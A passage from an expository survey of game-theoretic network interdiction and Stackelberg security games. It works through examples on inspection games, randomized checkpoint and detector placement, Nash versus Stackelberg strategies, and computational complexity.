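Bahamondes and Dahan (2024), in *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, treat the 1995 game as a special case of a more general one. Their defender places several imperfect detectors, each of which monitors a set of components, while an attacker strikes several components at once. If the possible detector locations are arcs and the components are paths, a detector on an arc monitors every path through it. The general game can represent several inspectors and a coordinated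 group of smugglers, but it can no longer be solved easily by maximum flow. Even when the defender knows the attacker's probabilities, placing the detectors optimally is NP-hard. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin extended the idea of the 1995 game to an interdictor who randomizes against a whole flow.

### When does the order of play matter?

The inspection game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In a zero-sum game with fixed plans, it never hurts to move second. If the interdictor has to show its checkpoint on the three roads, the evader avoids it and the chance of detection is 0. If the evader has to announce his road, he chooses road 3, the interdictor meets him there, and the chance is 0.25. Nehme gives a short proof of the general rule. If D(x, P) is the chance of detection, then

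> max over x of min over P of D(x, P) ≤ min over P of max over x of D(x, P).

With mixed strategies, the two sides are equal. On the three roads, both are 0.125, whichever player announces its probabilities first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this equality holds for every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of plans.

Nehme explains the result with a more general theorem by Ky Fan. Roughly, the order of moves doesn't matter if any weighted average of two options is also an option, and if the payoff is concave in the maximizing player's choice and convex in the minimizing player's. Mixed strategies meet both conditions, because an average of two probability distributions is a distribution and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. Fixed plans don't meet the first condition, because a defender can't put half a checkpoint on road 1 and half on road 2.

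A player who can divide its effort finely may not need a lottery at all. Washburn (2006), in *Continuous Network Interdiction*, studies roadside bombs, which sweeping teams try to clear before a convoy sets them off. Suppose convoys set off each bomb on a road at rate d and each sweeping team removes it at rate β. With y teams on the road, and ignoring other traffic, convoys set off a fraction

> d / (d + β · y)

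of the bombs. Suppose d is 2 on one road and 1 on another, β is 1, and there are three teams. Two teams should sweep the busier road and one the quieter road. Convoys then set off half the bombs on either road, so the bombers gain nothing from learning how the teams are divided.

In a zero-sum game, a defender that randomizes can publish its probabilities without doing any worse, but it has to hide the result of the draw. The same equipment can therefore call for either kind of model, depending on whether the attacker can see where it is. In one version of Nehme's problem, smugglers see the radiation detectors. In another, every border crossing has an identical black box, and only some of the boxes contain a detector. Hiding the detectors also makes the planner's problem easier to solve. The one-country problem is NP-complete when the detectors are visible, but it takes only polynomial time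 when they are hidden and all cost the same, because the planner can choose a probability for each crossing instead of a single set of crossings.

### What is a Stackelberg security game?

A Stackelberg security game has a defender with a limited number of guards and an attacker who chooses one target. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) give the standard definition in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. Each target has four payoffs: one for each player if it is attacked while guarded, and one for each player if it is attacked while unguarded. The definition requires only that guarding a target makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker.

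The defender commits to a mixed strategy over the possible assignments of guards. The coverage probability c(t) is the chance that target t has a guard. If D₁(t) and D₀(t) are the defender's payoffs with and without a guard, an attack on t gives the defender an expected payoff of

> c(t) · D₁(t) + (1 − c(t)) · D₀(t),

and the attacker's expected payoff has the same form.

Coverage probabilities make the game much smaller. There are about 5 × 10^20 ways to place 20 guards at 100 targets, but only 100 coverage probabilities. If any guard can protect any one target, the defender can achieve every set of coverage probabilities that sums to no more than the number of guards. For example, two guards can cover three targets with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 by guarding targets 1 and 2 on 50% of days, targets 1 and 3 on 40%, and targets 2 and 3 on 10%.

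Real guards may have less freedom. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so each assignment covers a pair of flights. Korzhyk and colleagues call such a set of targets a schedule.

Suppose one guard protects an airport terminal and a railway station. The attacker prefers the terminal, perhaps for the publicity, but the defender would lose more from an attack on the station. If the guard is at the target attacked, the attack fails and both sides get 0.

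| Target | Attacker's gain without a guard | Defender's loss without a guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal | 6 | 4 |
| Station | 3 | 9 |

Let c be the probability that the guard is at the terminal. The attacker's expected payoff is 6 · (1 − c) at the terminal and 3 · c at the station, and these are equal when c is 2/3. If c is below 2/3, the attacker prefers the terminal, and the defender's expected loss is 4 · (1 − c). If c is above 2/3, the attacker prefers the station, and the expected loss is 9 · c. The defender should therefore guard the terminal as much as possible without making the attacker choose the station.

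At exactly 2/3 the attacker is indifferent. The defender loses 1.33 if the attacker chooses the terminal and 6 if the attacker chooses the station. The usual solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. It has three conditions:

1. The attacker makes a best response to whatever coverage the defender chooses.
2. When several responses are equally good for the attacker, the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender.
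3. The defender chooses the coverage that gives the best result under this behaviour.

A defender can usually get almost the same result without the tie-breaking rule. Guarding the terminal with probability 0.66 makes the attacker strictly prefer to attack it, and the defender's loss rises only to 1.36. Without the rule, though, there would be no best coverage, because the defender could always reduce the loss slightly by moving closer to 2/3.

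The defender may also be unsure what the attacker wants. A Bayesian security game has several attacker types, each with its own payoffs and probability. The defender chooses one coverage for all of them, and each type then picks its own best target. Suppose a second type of attacker can reach only the station. The defender should keep the guard at the terminal two thirds of the time if this type is less than 31% likely, and at the station all the time if it is more likely.

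The planner faced the same difficulty when placing detectors against several possible smugglers, and the computational complexity is similar. Korzhyk and colleagues cite proofs that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard in general, and that no good approximation guarantee is possible unless P = NP.

### How the two families differ

| | Classic stochastic interdiction | Inspection game of Washburn and Wood | Stackelberg security game |
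| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | The interdictor, whether an attacker or an authority | Order does not matter | The side that guards the targets |
| What the follower sees | The plan, and often which attacks succeeded | At most the probabilities | The probabilities, but not the draw |
| Source of chance | Nature | Nature and the interdictor | The defender, and sometimes nature |
| Payoffs | Usually opposed | Opposed | May not be opposed |
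| Structure | A network | A network | Usually separate targets |

Brown and colleagues describe their models as "Stackelberg games, as opposed to two-person, zero-sum games" to emphasize that each side can see what the other has done. The names can mislead because the payoffs in their basic models are still opposed, with the attacker maximizing the same cost that the defender minimizes.

Among interdiction models, the defender-attacker model is most like a security game, because the defender acts first in both. The two differ in whether the protection can be moved. Suppose two subway stations are worth 10 and 6 to both sides, and a guard makes a station safe. A guard who always stands at the more valuable station leaves a loss of 6 at the other. A guard who spends 62.5% of the time there and the rest at the other station leaves an expected loss of 3.75 at either one. A police patrol can split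 its time this way, but someone building a concrete barrier has to accept the loss of 6.

Tsai and colleagues reject shortest-path interdiction for patrolling a subway because it gives a fixed defence that an attacker could study and avoid. The objection is fair for patrols, but not for bomb damage or permanent barriers.

Interdiction models also don't require opposed payoffs, although they usually assume them. For example, the evader in Bayrak and Bailey's model has inaccurate information about the network and minimizes estimated rather than true travel time, so his aim is not exactly opposed to the interdictor's.

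The network makes a bigger difference, because coverage probabilities no longer contain all the information the defender needs. Suppose a route has two arcs in a row, and each has a checkpoint on half the days, so its coverage probability is 0.5. An evader always meets a checkpoint if the two alternate, but gets through half the time if they appear on the same days.

In *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction*, Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues say this indirect protection is why nobody had found an equally compact model for networks. They study a hybrid of the two families, in which a defender places checkpoints on streets and an attacker travels from an entry point to one of several targets. Payoffs are opposed, but the targets differ in value.

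The minimum cut can then be a poor guide. Suppose separate roads lead to targets worth 10 and 2, and the defender has one checkpoint that never misses. Splitting its time evenly over the cut leaves an expected loss of 5 at the target worth 10. Covering the road to that target five sixths of the time, and the other road the rest of the time, leaves an expected loss of 1.67 at either target.

### What changes when payoffs are not opposed?

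A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. It is the usual solution when players move simultaneously. In a zero-sum game with mixed strategies, it gives the same value as a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, so the defender does not need to know whether the attacker has observed the defender's strategy.

In other games, committing first can be an advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example, with the row player's payoff first:

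| | Column c | Column d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row a is better for the row player whatever the column player does. If they move simultaneously, the row player picks a, the column player responds with c, and each gets 1. But if the row player commits to playing a and b with equal probability, the column player is indifferent between c and d and chooses d under the tie-breaking rule. The row player then gets 2.5 on average. The commitment works because it includes b, which the row player would otherwise never play.

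A leader that can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium under this tie-breaking rule, because it can always commit to its Nash strategy. Secrecy can hurt the defender when the game is not zero-sum, although it never does in a zero-sum game. Nehme cites work by Zhuang and Bier on defending against both terrorism and natural disasters, in which the defender may do better by revealing its plan.

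The zero-sum assumption can still be a sensible precaution. If the defender of the terminal and station assumes that the attacker simply wants to cause as much damage as possible, it should guard the terminal with probability 4/13. The two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Chance that the guard is at the terminal | Expected loss from an attack on the terminal | Expected loss from an attack on the station |
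| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the attacker maximizes damage | 4/13 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Use the attacker's estimated payoffs | 2/3 | 1.33 | 6 |

Using the attacker's payoffs halves the loss if the estimates are right. If they are wrong, the loss could be more than twice the maximum under the cautious policy. Brown and colleagues assume that both sides value targets alike to guard against such errors. If the attacker's values differ, the defence may do better than predicted. Security games give up that protection for a better result against the attacker the defender expects.

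### When do Stackelberg and Nash strategies agree?

A defender may not know whether the attacker has watched the guards, because surveillance takes effort and some guards work undercover. Korzhyk and colleagues show that in many security games the defender can use the same strategy either way, even when the two sides' payoffs are not directly opposed.

Their argument starts with the defender's minimax strategies, which minimize the attacker's best expected payoff. They prove that these are exactly the strategies the defender can use in a Nash equilibrium. The defender's own payoffs affect the attacker's equilibrium strategy, but not which coverage the defender should choose.

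The proof replaces the game with a zero-sum one in which the defender's payoffs are the negatives of the attacker's. In either game, the value of guarding a target is the probability of an attack there times the difference a guard makes to the defender's payoff. Rescaling the attack probabilities therefore turns an equilibrium of one game into an equilibrium of the other, with the same coverage. For the terminal and station, the zero-sum game has attack probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Multiplying these by 6/4 and 3/9 and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives 9/13 and 4/13, the attack probabilities in the original game's Nash equilibrium.

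It also follows that Nash equilibria in these games are interchangeable. If there are several, the defender can take its strategy from any one of them and the attacker from any other, and the result is still an equilibrium.

Strong Stackelberg strategies are also minimax strategies if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. If the defender's coverage left the attacker's best payoff higher than necessary, the defender could guard all of the attacker's favourite targets a little more while keeping them the favourites. The defender would then do better whichever one the attacker chose, so the original coverage would not be optimal. The condition matters because this change may require the defender to reduce the coverage of some targets without changing the others.

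By the theorem, the guard in the terminal and station example should be at the terminal with probability 2/3 whether or not the attacker is watching. But the defender loses less if the attacker watches. An attacker who watches the guard strikes the terminal, and the defender loses 1.33 on average. In the Nash equilibrium, where the attacker does not watch, the attacker strikes the station with probability 4/13, and the defender loses 2.77 on average.

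If the guards are interchangeable and each can cover any one target, the best coverage is usually unique as well. The exception is when some target would give the attacker exactly the minimax payoff even with a guard always there.

Scheduling constraints can make the defender's Stackelberg strategy differ from its Nash equilibrium strategy. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single guard has to cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

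| Target | Attacker's payoff with a guard | Attacker's payoff without | Defender's payoff with a guard | Defender's payoff without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker never wants to attack targets 3 or 4, and the defender would much rather see an attack on target 1 than on target 2. A defender who can commit guards targets 1 and 2 together half the time. Both targets then give the attacker an expected payoff of 3.5, the attacker chooses target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. Guarding this pair more often would make the attacker switch to target 2, so the defender guards targets 3 and 4 the rest of the time, even though nobody will attack them.

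If the attacker can't see the coverage, wasting the guard in this way doesn't affect the attack. The defender always guards the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the guard could cover just target 2, the defender would cover both targets two thirds of the time and only target 2 otherwise, for a payoff of 9.67. This strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the conflict would disappear.

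Agreement can also fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once, even without schedules. In another example, the defender has one guard and the attacker strikes two of three targets. The defender loses 11 from an attack on target 1, or 10 if it is guarded, and 3 from an attack on either of the other targets, or 0 if it is guarded. The attacker gains 3 from attacking target 1, or 1 if it is guarded, and 2 from attacking either of the others, or 0 if it is guarded.

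A defender who can commit puts the guard at target 1 two thirds of the time. The guard would do little good there during an attack, but its presence leads the attacker to choose the other two targets, and the expected loss is 5. If the attacker can't see the guard, the guard has no deterrent effect, so the defender leaves target 1 unguarded and divides the guard's time between the other two. The expected loss rises to 12.5.

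Committing may still be better when the defender isn't sure whether the attacker is watching. Suppose an attacker who can't see the guard expects the Nash coverage and uses the Nash strategy. The defender then loses about 12.8 with the Stackelberg coverage, only 0.3 more than with the Nash coverage. If the attacker is watching, the defender loses 7.5 less with the Stackelberg coverage, so that coverage is better on average when the chance of being watched is above about 4%. This threshold depends on the payoffs and on what an attacker who can't see the guard expects.

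Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often a Stackelberg strategy is not also a Nash strategy by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, this happened in generally fewer than 6% of games, and in none once there were enough schedules to choose from. It was much more common with two or three simultaneous attacks. They drew the payoffs at random from whole numbers between −10 and 10, so these percentages may not carry over to real targets.

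Korzhyk and colleagues also propose a model in which the attacker sees the defender's probabilities with some known chance. A coverage that is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy is also an equilibrium strategy in this model, whatever that chance is. When the two solutions differ, the best coverage may match neither, and they leave designing efficient algorithms for that case to later work.

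## How much does an interdictor gain by acting at random?

In the inspection game on three roads, hiding the checkpoint raises the chance of catching a smuggler from 0 to 0.125. The smuggler takes only one road, but an operator who moves bulk traffic can use every road at once. Randomizing against such an operator may gain a lot or nothing, depending on where the network's bottlenecks are.

Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, let the interdictor draw at random which Γ arcs to remove. The operator knows the probability of each attack but has to plan the flow before learning which one the interdictor has drawn. Write q(y) for the probability of attack y and x(e) for the planned flow on arc e. Let S(y, x) be the largest flow that can still reach the sink when the removed arcs carry nothing and every other arc carries at most its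 planned amount. The interdictor wants to

> minimize over q the maximum over x of Σ q(y) · S(y, x).

The highway with two parallel bridges carries 10 truckloads a day. If the interdictor can destroy only one bridge, a fixed plan stops no trucks, because the operator can send them all over the other bridge. If the interdictor chooses the bridge by tossing a coin, only 5 truckloads get through on average, however the operator divides the trucks.

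An interdictor who can destroy one of three parallel roads, with capacities 10, 8 and 6, does worse by acting at random. The operator fills all three roads, so the interdictor should always destroy the largest, which leaves a flow of 14. Destroying a smaller road some of the time would let more through on average.

### Worth as much as seeing the flow

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that an interdictor who hides the draw does exactly as well as one who sees the planned flow before striking:

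> min over q of max over x of Σ q(y) · S(y, x) = max over x of min over y of S(y, x).

In the bridge example, an interdictor who can see the plan destroys the busier bridge, so the operator does best to send 5 truckloads over each. Five then arrive, the same number as with the coin toss.

The proof has three steps:

1. The operator gains nothing from a lottery of its own. Instead of drawing one of two flows, it can send the average of the two, and at least as much traffic then survives any attack as would survive on average from the draw.
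2. The proof can therefore let both players choose probabilities, and as in the inspection game, it makes no difference who announces them first. The operator has infinitely many possible flows, so this step needs a minimax theorem by Abraham Wald that allows for them.
3. If the operator announces first, the interdictor knows what it faces and has no use for a lottery. It simply picks the most damaging attack.

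### Up to Γ + 1 times less traffic

A fixed plan can leave up to Γ + 1 times as much flow as the best random one, and Bertsimas and colleagues describe networks that come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose 100 arcs of capacity 1 lead from the source to a junction, five arcs of unlimited capacity lead from the junction to the sink, and the interdictor can remove four arcs.

The interdictor's best fixed plan is to remove four small arcs, which leaves a flow of 96 units. Removing four of the five unlimited arcs under a fixed plan doesn't reduce the flow, because the fifth can carry all 100 units. With a random plan, the interdictor removes four of the unlimited arcs and chooses at random which one to leave. Each unit of flow has a one in five chance of having been sent along the remaining arc, so 20 units arrive on average.

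The ratio is 96/20 = 4.8, just below the limit of 5. With 1,000 small arcs it would be 996/200 = 4.98. Four removals barely reduce the capacity of the bottleneck formed by the small arcs, but they can destroy almost all of the unlimited arcs. When all arcs have the same capacity, this contrast disappears. The interdictor then does best by removing Γ arcs from a minimum cut and gains nothing by randomizing.

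The 20 units are an average, and the operator decides how much the result varies. If the operator sends 20 units along each unlimited arc, exactly 20 always arrive. If it sends everything along one arc, 100 units arrive one time in five and none otherwise. The average therefore overstates the protection for an interdictor who can't tolerate 100 units occasionally getting through.

To prove the limit, Bertsimas and colleagues consider an operator who sends at most θ along any arc. Losing Γ arcs then costs at most Γ · θ, so a planned total of V leaves at least V − Γ · θ. Let L be the largest value of V − Γ · θ that the operator can achieve. No random plan can leave less than L, because the operator can guarantee that much even against an interdictor who sees the flow. There are then two cases:

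- If V is less than (Γ + 1) · θ, some cut contains exactly Γ arcs that carry the full θ. Removing them leaves L, so a fixed plan does as well as any random one.
- Otherwise θ is at most V/(Γ + 1), so L is at least V/(Γ + 1). A fixed plan can always bring the flow down to V or less, so it leaves at most (Γ + 1) · L.

In the example with 100 small arcs, θ is 20, V is 100 and L is 100 − 4 · 20 = 20.

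When every attack uses one unit of resource, the dual of the operator's problem here is Wood's interdiction program without the whole-number requirement. L is therefore the value of the relaxation that a solver computes at the start of branch and bound. When Γ is 1, the attack fractions in the relaxation's solution are the interdictor's best attack probabilities.

### Can the traffic change course after the strike?

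In the model above, the operator can reroute traffic after the attack, but only within the amounts already planned for each arc. In a stricter version, each shipment is tied to one path and is lost if the interdictor has removed any arc on it. The distinction doesn't matter when the interdictor's plan is fixed, because the operator then sees the damage before planning anything.

Suppose 100 arcs of capacity 1 and one arc of capacity 150 lead to a junction, and three arcs of unlimited capacity lead from the junction to the sink. The interdictor can remove two arcs.

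| Interdictor's plan | Best attack | Flow that arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | The large entry arc and one small one | 99 |
| Random, with rerouting | Two of the three exits | 83.3 on average |
| Random, without rerouting | The large entry arc and one of the three exits | 66.7 on average |

With rerouting, attacking the large entry arc and one exit would leave a flow of 100, because traffic from the small arcs bound for the destroyed exit could switch to the other two, where the loss of the large arc has freed capacity. Without rerouting, a third of the traffic from the small arcs is lost. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the flow with rerouting is never more than Γ times the flow without it, and that some networks come arbitrarily close to that ratio.

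Without rerouting, the operator also has to choose the paths carefully. In an example from *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* (2017), the same arc flows can be split into paths so that 1 unit survives the worst attack or so that nothing does.

### How hard is it to find the best probabilities?

With a single removal, one linear program gives the best probabilities, and rerouting makes no difference. With more removals, the problem depends on whether traffic can be rerouted:

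| Interdictor's plan | Constant number of removals, at least two | Number of removals can grow | Most that the flow can exceed L, with four removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Fast in theory | NP-hard | 5 times |
| Random, with rerouting | Fast in theory | NP-hard | 4 times |
| Random, without rerouting | First proof of hardness was wrong | NP-hard | 1.8 times |

"Fast in theory" means that, for a given number of removals, the running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size. That power rises with the number of removals. The last column shows how well the relaxation works as an estimate. The estimate is most reliable for a random plan without rerouting, where the limit is 4/3 for two removals.

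Bertsimas and colleagues stated that the version without rerouting is NP-hard even with two removals, relying on a 2007 proof by Du and Chandrasekaran. Disser and Matuschke (2017) found a flaw in that proof in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow*. Du and Chandrasekaran had shown that it is hard to check whether a proposed dual solution satisfies all the constraints. This would imply that the problem is hard if the dual could have any objective, but in robust flow some of the objective's weights are always zero. The networks in the proof are easy to solve because each has a cut of only two arcs, so two removals can always stop all flow.

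Disser and Matuschke gave a new proof for the case where the number of removals can grow, which left the case of two removals open again. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even with two removals if the operator must ship whole units.

The difficulty comes largely from the cap on the number of removals. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, replace the cap with a price for each arc attacked, and also charge the operator for transport. Both players move at the same time and may randomize. Solving one minimum-cost flow problem then gives the operator's strategy, and a second fast algorithm converts the dual solution into the interdictor's attack probabilities. With transport costs, the interdictor may attack several arcs on the same path, so a single cut no longer identifies all the critical arcs.

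### When the opponent sees the draw

All these gains disappear if the opponent learns the result of the draw in time to act on it. The interdictor's expected result is then an average of the results of fixed plans, which can't be better than the best of them and can easily be worse. In the example with 100 small arcs, an operator who sees which four unlimited arcs are gone sends all 100 units along the fifth, whereas the best fixed plan limits the flow to 96. The random plan is still the better choice here unless the chance of a leak is above 95%.

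*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sensors that protect valuable sites. In its simplest example, separate routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, while a detected attack gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1.

If the attacker can see the sensor, it takes the other route and the defender gets −1. If the defender places the sensor by a hidden coin toss, each route is worth 1 to the attacker on average, so the attacker attacks both targets. The sensor catches one attack and misses the other, so the defender gets 0. Hiding the sensor provokes a second attack here, but the defender still does better than with a visible sensor.

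In the full model, the defender can put one sensor on each edge of a network, and chooses each sensor's type and whether it sends its data to a shared server. The plan must stay within a budget, the server's capacity and a limit on the chance of false alarms. The attacker may strike several targets at once, with one route to each, and reaches a target undetected only if every sensor on that route misses.

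Hiding the draw makes the attacker's problem harder. If the sensors are visible, finding the best routes is a shortest-path problem, as it was for the nuclear smuggler. If they are hidden, no set of edge lengths gives the right answer in general, because the sensors on different edges depend on the same draw. Lin and colleagues prove that finding even one best route is then NP-hard. The model still assumes the attacker finds one, so a real defender might do somewhat better than the model predicts.

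The defender's problem is NP-hard whether or not the sensors are visible. For visible sensors, Lin and colleagues propose a method called RADAR, which starts with the strongest sensor on every edge, downgrades sensors until the plan respects all the limits, and then tries upgrades and swaps. They tested it on 3,500 problems with four to eight nodes, small enough to check every placement:

| Method | Found the best placement | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall |
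| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RADAR | 47% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Downgrading only | 23% | 8.7% | 75% |
| Adding the best sensor each time | 14% | 43% | 78% |

The shortfalls are percentages of the range of the defender's possible payoffs. RADAR took a third of a millisecond on average, compared with 19 milliseconds for checking everything.

For hidden sensors, their method solves the game for a short list of placements and routes, then adds promising new ones, much like the double oracle algorithm. On networks of up to eight nodes, the defender's payoff differed from its value in the full game by less than 0.5% of the range on average. The largest difference was 4.3% when the attacker knew the probabilities and 15.7% when the players moved simultaneously. A search limited to routes that are best against one placement found the attacker's best response to the lottery 54% of the time, while a broader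 search found it 99% of the time.

The tests use tiny networks and measure how close the shortcuts come to exact answers, not how much an interdictor gains from a hidden random draw. Lin and colleagues also note that their records leave out some settings, including how they generated the payoffs, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

### Randomizing when the probabilities are in doubt

Sadana and Delage study an interdictor who can gain by acting at random even though the operator sees both the damage and the capacities before choosing a flow. The gain arises because the interdictor is unsure how likely each set of capacities is.

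Suppose that each day one of two roads is open and can carry 10 truckloads, while the other is closed. The interdictor can attack one road but does not know how often each is open. If it always attacks the first road, all 10 truckloads get through in the worst case, when only the second road is ever open. If it tosses a coin to choose, it hits the open road half the time, so an average of 5 get through whatever the true probabilities are.

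The coin toss improves only the average outcome. An interdictor who judges plans by the average over the worst half of outcomes gets 10 with or without it. Sadana and Delage compare random and fixed plans for an interdictor who minimizes conditional value-at-risk over the worst 95% of outcomes, which is barely more cautious than minimizing the expected flow.

The comparison used a small grid with one removal and 100 sets of 20 sampled capacity scenarios. When the interdictor trusted the sampled probabilities, randomizing never helped, as theory predicts. At the highest level of doubt, randomizing made no difference in 78 sets, improved the worst-case result by less than 1% in 14, and improved it by 4.67% on average in the other eight. The average gain over all 100 sets was therefore at most about half a percent.

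Sadana and Delage then tested those eight pairs of plans on 100,000 new scenarios. The random plan did better in every case, by 19% on average. This gain is larger, but it applies only to cases they had selected because randomizing helped. In each case, some fixed plan would have done at least as well as the random one, because the new scenarios came from a single known distribution. The interdictor couldn't tell from 20 scenarios which plan that was, so randomizing hedged against picking the wrong one.

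### Delaying a traveller

Randomizing can also help an interdictor who wants to cause delay. Take the earlier example of three roads that take 3, 4 and 6 hours, where an attack adds 5 hours. The best fixed attack hits the 3-hour road, and the driver takes 4 hours. If the interdictor instead attacks the 3-hour road with probability 0.6 and the 4-hour road with probability 0.4, all three roads take 6 hours on average, so the driver can't expect to do better than that without knowing which road was attacked. If he does know, he takes 4 hours or 3, for an average of 3.6, which is worse for the interdictor than the fixed attack. Randomizing is still better if the chance that he finds out is below about 83%.

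Holzmann (2019), in *Network Interdiction under Uncertainty*, studies an interdictor who places several interdictions independently, so more than one can land on the same arc. In one example with two interdictions, the direct route costs the evader 3.9 normally, 4.8 after one hit and 11.1 after two. The best fixed plan hits the direct route once and another arc once, and the evader pays 4.8. Hitting the direct route twice would be a waste, because the evader would switch to a route that costs 4.5. A random plan can use the threat of a double hit. If each interdiction lands on the direct route half the time, its expected cost is

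> 0.25 · 3.9 + 0.5 · 4.8 + 0.25 · 11.1 = 6.15.

The interdictor spreads the remaining probability over the other arcs. The evader's cheapest route then has an expected cost of 5.43, 13% more than under the fixed plan.

If every hit on an arc adds the same cost, a linear program finds the best probabilities. Holzmann and Smith (2021) prove in *The Shortest Path Interdiction Problem with Randomized Interdiction Strategies* that the problem becomes NP-hard when each extra hit adds more than the last, and also when each adds less. If each adds more, the interdictor wants hits to land on the same arc and does best by giving every interdiction the same probabilities. If each adds less, the interdictor wants to avoid hitting the same arc repeatedly. For that case, Holzmann gives a fast algorithm that achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in the evader's cost.

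Exact answers are hard to get even on small networks. Holzmann tried a sampling method with 50 scenarios on 15 networks of 10 nodes and 27 arcs, and it solved only three within two hours. A general-purpose solver finished each network within 20 seconds, but without a guarantee that its answer was the best.

### Bombed bridges, detectors and patrols

Most physical attacks can't stay secret for long, because drivers soon find out that a bridge is down. Secrecy may help the attacker on the first day, when convoys are already on their way, but the damage lasts much longer.

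The advantage can run out quickly. In the example with 100 small arcs, suppose the operator has to plan the first day's flow without seeing the damage but sees it from the second day on. The random attack lets 20 units through on the first day and 100 on every later day, while the best fixed attack lets 96 through every day. The random attack is better overall only if the operator repairs the damage in less than 20 days.

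Patrols and checkpoints can move, so the interdictor can draw new locations at random every day. Ticket inspection is a natural example, and Holzmann cites several studies of it. Regular passengers may know roughly how often inspectors board a line, but they must decide whether to buy a ticket before they know if an inspector will be on the train.

A permanent radiation detector falls in between, because the planner can choose its location at random and hide it among identical black boxes, as in Nehme's model, but makes that choice only once. Smugglers who find out which boxes are empty can use those crossings until someone moves the detectors, whereas information about where a patrol is today will be out of date tomorrow.

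## How are randomized defences computed on large networks?

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to every set of arcs the budget allows, and the opponent may have even more routes. A street grid with five rows of five junctions has 40 streets, so there are 658,008 ways to place five checkpoints. There are 8,512 routes from one corner to the opposite corner that don't visit a junction twice, so a table of every placement against every route would have 5.6 billion entries. A grid with ten rows of ten junctions has about 1.5 billion placements and 4 × 10^19 routes.

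Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, faced these numbers in Mumbai, where police began setting up random road checkpoints after the terrorist attacks of 2008. In their game, the defender is the interdictor and places r checkpoints that never miss. The attacker is an evader who drives from the coast to one of several targets. If V(P) is the value of the target at the end of path P and q(y) is the probability of placement y, the defender wants to

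> minimize z
>
> subject to z ≥ V(P) · (the sum of q(y) over all placements y with no checkpoint on P) for every path P,

with probabilities that sum to 1. This is a linear program, but it has a variable for every placement and a constraint for every path. Even writing it down is impossible for a real city.

### Working with coverage probabilities

When guards protect separate targets, the defender needs only one coverage probability per target. Iwashita and colleagues credit this approach, which Kiekintveld and colleagues introduced in 2009, with raising the size of solvable games by several orders of magnitude. On a network, the natural counterpart is the probability c(e) of a checkpoint on each arc e. Tsai and colleagues also give each junction i a number d(i), which estimates the chance of catching the attacker before he gets there. Their program is equivalent to the following:

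> minimize z
>
> subject to z ≥ V(t) · (1 − d(t)) for every target t,
>
> d(j) ≤ d(i) + c(e) for every arc e from junction i to junction j,
>
> and Σ c(e) ≤ r,

with d equal to 0 at the entry points and every probability between 0 and 1. This program is tiny, with one variable per arc and one per junction. It is exact for a single checkpoint, because the chances of meeting it on the different arcs of a path add up. With more checkpoints, they may not.

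Suppose three parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, a single road continues from there to a target worth 2, and the defender has two checkpoints. The program covers each parallel road with probability 3/5 and the last road with probability 1/5. It predicts that the defender will catch 3/5 of attacks on the first target and 4/5 of attacks on the second, for an expected loss of 0.4 at either target.

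No schedule can achieve this. Whenever one checkpoint is on the last road, the other has to be on a parallel road, and an attacker who takes that road to the second target meets both, although one would have stopped him. The best schedule with these coverage probabilities catches only 11/15 of attacks on the second target, so the expected loss there is 2 · 4/15 = 0.53.

The best possible defence has different coverage probabilities. Two thirds of the time, it guards two of the parallel roads, and the rest of the time it guards the last road and one parallel road, choosing the parallel roads at random. Its expected loss is 0.44 at either target.

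Jain and colleagues mistakenly state that the first defence loses at least 0.8 in this example, but their general formula gives 0.53. The formula still supports their conclusion that the program's error has no limit. If the second target is worth 100, the program predicts a loss of 0.50, and the real loss is at least 16.9. A defender who always guards the last road and picks one parallel road at random loses only 0.67.

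This is consistent with the guarantee from Tsai and colleagues of at least 1 − (1 − 1/r)^r of the optimum with r checkpoints, or 75% with two, because their program measures success by the total value of the targets that survive. The two targets are worth 101 in total, so a defence that loses 16.9 still preserves 83% of the value. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the loss is 25 times larger than necessary.

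The error was also large in tests on parts of Mumbai's road map, with two checkpoints and three targets worth 500 on average. On a map with 45 junctions, the coverage method failed to find the best defence in 90% of trials. It added 215 to the expected loss on average, and 721 in the worst case.

### The double oracle algorithm

Jain and colleagues instead used an algorithm that keeps only a short list of whole placements and a short list of whole paths. McMahan and colleagues had proposed it in 2003 for large two-player games. It uses oracles, which are subroutines that find one player's best response to the other player's mixed strategy.

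1. Start with at least one placement for the defender and one path for the attacker.
2. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the listed placements and paths. This gives a mixed strategy for each.
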